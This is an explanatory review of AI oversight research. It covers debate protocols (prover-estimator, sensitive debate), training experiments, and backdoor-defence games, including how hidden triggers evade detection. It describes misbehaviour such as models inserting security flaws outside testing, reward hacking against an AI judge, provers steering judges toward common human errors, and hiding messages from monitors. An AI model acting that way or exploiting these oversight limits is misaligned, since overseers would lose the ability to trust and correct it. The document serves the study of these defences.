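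1. The prover answers the question yes or no.
2. The estimator states a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a provisional answer, and the prover earns a small starting reward if it matches its own.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims. A random draw from these, combined by a rule fixed in advance, gives a new answer to the current claim.
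5. The prover earns a reward if the new answer differs from the old probability in the direction it named, and pays a penalty if the difference goes the other way. The estimator's payoff is always the exact opposite.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for it.
7. After d rounds, the human judge's answer replaces the random draw.

In symbols, the reward in round k is

ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (new answer − old probability),

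where a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The count k runs down from d to 0, so each round is worth ρ times as much as the one before.

The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. For an argument based on 99 studies, it depends on how the studies combine:

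| Argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 studies must be right | 1 of 99 | 99 |
| A majority must be right, and 50 support the claim | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| A majority must be right, and 66 support the claim | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
| A majority must be right, and all 99 support the claim | 50 of 99 | 2.0 |

Stability makes the estimator lose reward when it gives false probabilities. Suppose the right answer is yes, the prover answers yes, and the estimator gives yes a probability of 0. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, the starting reward is 1/64, and the later weights are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The prover does not receive the starting reward and objects that the probability is too low. If the estimator then gives correct probabilities for the subclaims, the new answer is yes and the prover receives 1/16. To keep the answer at no, the estimator has to be wrong by at least 1/4 about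 some subclaim, and the prover picks the one with the largest error. If the estimator gives correct probabilities in the next round, it loses at least 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If it gives false ones again, it must be wrong by at least 1/16 about some later subclaim, and it loses that full amount when the judge answers. In each case, the estimator loses at least 1/16 by withholding 1/64 from the prover.

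A dishonest prover with an obfuscated argument gains nothing on average from the later rounds. When it splits a false claim F into A and "A implies F", the estimator treats exactly one of them as false and assigns each a probability of one half. The prover has no better information about which one is false, so it cannot do better than chance by picking a subclaim and calling its probability too high or too low.

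The main theorem has two halves. The first requires an honest prover that can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up and that uses a ρ-stable decomposition. Such a prover earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, however powerful. The second half holds even for unstable arguments. For every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

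(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η shrinks as the estimator's computation grows. In the example with ρ = 4 and two rounds, a perfect prover earns at least 1/64 and one that is right 70% of the time earns at most about 0.7/64. Training that rewards the prover should therefore favour correct answers. More precisely, the theorem covers a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator chooses its best reply.

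The main theorem originally contained an error. Three researchers who later became co-authors found it and corrected the definition of stability in the July 2026 version.

This result solves only part of the problem that Barnes and Christiano raised. The protocol rejects obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects honest arguments with the same structure, so the judge still cannot trust a true claim whose only proofs are long and fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That seems sensible, though many practical arguments combine both kinds of claim.

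### What the estimator costs

The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that, averaged over the questions, the prover cannot distinguish answers sampled from them from the right answers. The estimator does not have to be able to work out the right answers itself. Pseudorandom strings are similarly indistinguishable from coin tosses to an observer with limited computing power.

This still takes more computation than the prover uses. The theorem gives the estimator a circuit whose size is of order

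q × 2³^q × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate may run the prover once. The exponent in the second factor is 3q, so that factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten. For 99 studies it would be around 10⁸⁹, so the theorem is practical only when each claim has very few subclaims. The last factor matters too, because η must be smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for the payoffs to reveal anything. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, 1/η² is more than 10¹³. These are upper bounds, and a cheaper estimator may exist.

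A more serious limitation is that nobody can carry out the construction in the proof. The construction starts with an estimator that assigns every answer equal probability. Whenever some test based on the prover can distinguish the estimates from the true answers, the construction adjusts the estimates to counter that test. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished estimator is fairly small. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which in general take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists without giving a feasible way to find one, a limitation that V-information shares.

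In its research agenda on complexity theory, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks whether an exponential-time construction is unavoidable. The institute suspects it is, and also asks what natural assumptions would make a polynomial-time version work.

### A simpler protocol and a matching limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed much of this difficulty. In its method, the prover lists the subclaims and states an answer to each. The opponent first checks whether the argument is more sensitive to mistakes than the rules allow. If it is, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim, until the judge answers the last one.

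Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim that is false. At least 17 of those 66 answers must then be wrong, so a random choice among them finds a wrong one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. For other kinds of argument, the opponent assigns weights to the subclaims so that any set of mistakes large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is ρ. The opponent then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, which finds a mistake with probability at least 1/ρ in each round and at least 1/ρᵈ over the whole debate.

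With 99 subclaims per claim and four rounds, the full argument has about 96 million endpoints. If ρ is 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 256 chance of catching a false claim, even if the opponent doesn't know which answers are false. Running about 1,770 debates raises that chance to 99.9%.

This protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees are stronger because they hold for every question rather than on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. The main drawback is now the number of repetitions.

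Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose every step of the decomposition has sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the ends of the branches are different. Then a judge who answers m questions can distinguish a true conclusion from some false one with an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ, even with an honest opponent and the complete argument in view. For the 1,024-step logical argument, ρ is 2 and d is 10, so 100 questions give an advantage of at most about 10%. When every step of an argument must hold, debate cannot substantially improve on reading the whole argument, as Barnes and Christiano had suspected in 2020.

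The limit applies when the protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Protocols that use the internal structure of a computation can do far better, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could be adapted to human judgement. It remains open whether a protocol could make more use of the opponent's ability to solve problems.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover with no opponent. Its protocol works for computations that still give the right result when a small share ε of the judge's answers are wrong. If the computation consults the judge in d successive stages, the judge must give about d/ε answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten stages and an ε of 1%, that is around 1,000 answers. Li and colleagues point out that this method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas debaters can develop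 their arguments as they go.

### Debate with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. A stronger model acted as the judge. When a one-billion-parameter model played both prover and estimator, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. Subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

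Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, but say the failure does not refute the theory. The evidence for a structural cause is weak because the models were small, the runs lasted only around a hundred steps, and the prover hardly changed, so it had not learned to exploit anything. The experiments also did not test for obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was meant to address.

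Simpler forms of debate have produced better results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. When a single model trained against the judge, its reward kept rising while its true accuracy soon peaked and fell. With debate, accuracy rose along with the reward. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which only one model argues before the judge. Debate improved judgements on code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain ability level.

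These results are encouraging for judges who can follow the arguments, but a convincing test of obfuscation would need arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. AISI's *Learning Theory* raises another concern. Guarantees about an equilibrium apply only if training gets close enough to it. Even then, prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers to only a fraction 1 − ε of questions. With an ε of 0.1%, a system that makes a million decisions could get 1,000 wrong, and any one of those errors could matter if the decisions are dangerous enough.

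All the theorems also assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. A prover that learns which questions people systematically get wrong could steer debates towards them.

### Recognising a hidden trigger

A developer inspecting a model has the same kind of problem as a judge with a long argument. The weights determine what the model will do on every input, and the developer can run the model on any input, but there are far too many to try them all. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a rare input, called the trigger, and almost normally on all others.

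Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of a model can detect certain hidden behaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore studied an easier task, which is to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define the task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a source of inputs and an ordinary function f from some class.
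2. Chance selects the trigger, a random input from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees a full description of the function and may collect as many examples of its behaviour as time allows. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins almost every time, even against an attacker who knows it.

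The trigger must be random. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, it could start with a function that already behaved oddly on that input and then remove the oddity. The defender could not tell which of the two functions was the normal one.

For a defender with unlimited computation, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class, which also determines how many examples a learner needs. The highest probability of winning that any defender can guarantee is

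max(½, 1 − c × VC × ε),

where c stays between two positive constants. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defender can win by learning what the function would normally do. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor may affect one input in a million. The defender trains many predictors, each on a separate batch of 200,000 examples labelled by the suspect function. At most 18% of such batches contain an affected input, and a predictor trained on an unaffected batch is wrong on at most 0.5% of new inputs on average. The defender then takes a majority vote of the predictors on the input in question and raises the alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's output. This strategy wins at least about 98.5% of games.

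If the backdoor may affect one input in 1,000, every strategy fails, including this one. The attacker can use 1,000 inputs that the class can label in any pattern. Changing one label then produces another pattern that is no more unusual than the original.

### When defence is easier than learning

The predictor in that proof takes exponential time. If the class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can use the efficient learner instead, and the same voting strategy runs in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues conclude that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as the backdoor affects few enough inputs.

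The converse is false, at least when all programs can consult a shared source of random values. If each function in a class looks up its outputs in a different part of that source, no efficient learner can predict these functions. But any two of them almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no second function close enough to the first, and the defender wins by default.

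This example seems like a technicality, so they also allow each function's description to include a single exception. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor, and learning is as hard as before. The defender only has to read the description and check whether the input is the exception. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the shared random source if one-way functions exist.

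Small decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf that comes after k bits. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more bits to reach a leaf.

Suppose the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path in both, so those two paths must contain at least 40 questions between them. Because the trigger is random, its path in the original tree is almost certainly shorter than 20 questions, so its path in the backdoored tree must be longer than 20. The defender can therefore flag any input whose path is at least 20 questions long. This check takes a single run of the tree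 and no training examples.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it relies on how the function computes its output. Such defences may be harder to design for other classes of functions. In a Boolean formula, for instance, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, but an equivalent formula can contain the same backdoor without one.

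For small circuits in general, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the full circuit and the trigger, if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist. The second is that programs can be scrambled by an indistinguishability obfuscator, which preserves what a program does while making it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from. Cryptographers have built such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always succeed, because the backdoor can affect as few as one input in 2ⁿ.

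| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Parities with correct labels | Yes | Yes |
| Small decision trees, all inputs equally likely | Unknown from random examples | Yes |
| Functions that use a shared random source | No | Yes |
| Small Boolean formulae | No, under a specific cryptographic assumption | Open |
| All small circuits | No, if one-way functions exist | No, under the two assumptions above |

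### Confirming a bad input and finding one

In the game, the defender receives the trigger and only has to recognise it, whereas a developer who tests a model before release has to find it. AISI calls a version of this problem "eliciting bad contexts". For example, if a model behaves well in tests but would insert a security flaw into code in some other situation, the task is to construct that situation in advance.

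The developer can often confirm a proposed answer easily by running the model and looking at what it does, but finding an answer may be infeasible, as with the key to a cipher. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts to search.

This is easier in one respect than eliciting latent knowledge, where nobody can recognise the right answer even after hearing it. The advantage disappears if the bad behaviour is hard to spot, such as a subtle flaw in a large program. A bad output may also be weak evidence, because people can provoke many models into harmful replies with contrived prompts, so the developer needs to find a situation that the model might actually encounter.

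Asking a model to name its trigger might not work even if the model were willing to help, because the reversal curse may leave it unable to name a trigger it reacts to. AISI lists as an open question whether models contain enough information to construct triggering situations.

### Whether ordinary training produces cryptographic structure

The impossibility results describe what a skilled attacker could do on purpose. Ordinary training has no such attacker, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would produce the same structures by accident. Gradient descent struggles with parities over many bits, and a partly built cipher would usually be as useless as a partly correct parity. AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* notes that a known method for undetectable backdoors requires a network with special algebraic structure, and that cryptographically strong ways of hiding messages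 in text usually need much deeper circuits than a language model has. AISI leaves open whether a network could learn such circuits and whether training would reward it for doing so.

Christiano and colleagues accept that their obfuscated circuits are unlikely to arise in ordinary training, but they consider it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in an informal sense. An overseer who cannot understand a model has much the same problem whether or not a theorem explains why. Researchers already find neural networks very hard to reverse-engineer, although nobody designed them to be.

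The objection is therefore convincing against the claim that cryptography makes every trained model impossible to inspect. It does not apply to models downloaded from an untrusted source, which could have planted the behaviour deliberately. Developers who train their own models can also examine the training data and every stage of training, an advantage the game leaves out. In the proof for small circuits, a defender who had the attacker's original secret key could easily recognise the trigger.

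AISI suggests a model of computation that might be closer to real networks, in which a small circuit makes the high-level decisions and calls learned subroutines that nobody fully understands. Most encryption needs large circuits, so the known hardness results might not hold if the top-level circuit has to be small. This limit on size would help only if the subroutines could not hide the encryption themselves. AISI also asks for a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Small Boolean formulae are one candidate.

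Even a positive answer might not apply to a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. The game's trigger is random, whereas the conditions that trigger the model's bad behaviour would come from its design and training data. The voting defence trains new predictors on the suspect model's outputs. If ordinary training produced the bad behaviour the first time, it might produce it again in the predictors, which would then vote for the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences that could identify the computation by which a model detects that it is no longer in training. So far they have few examples of such defences, and the main one works on decision trees, which are far simpler than language models.
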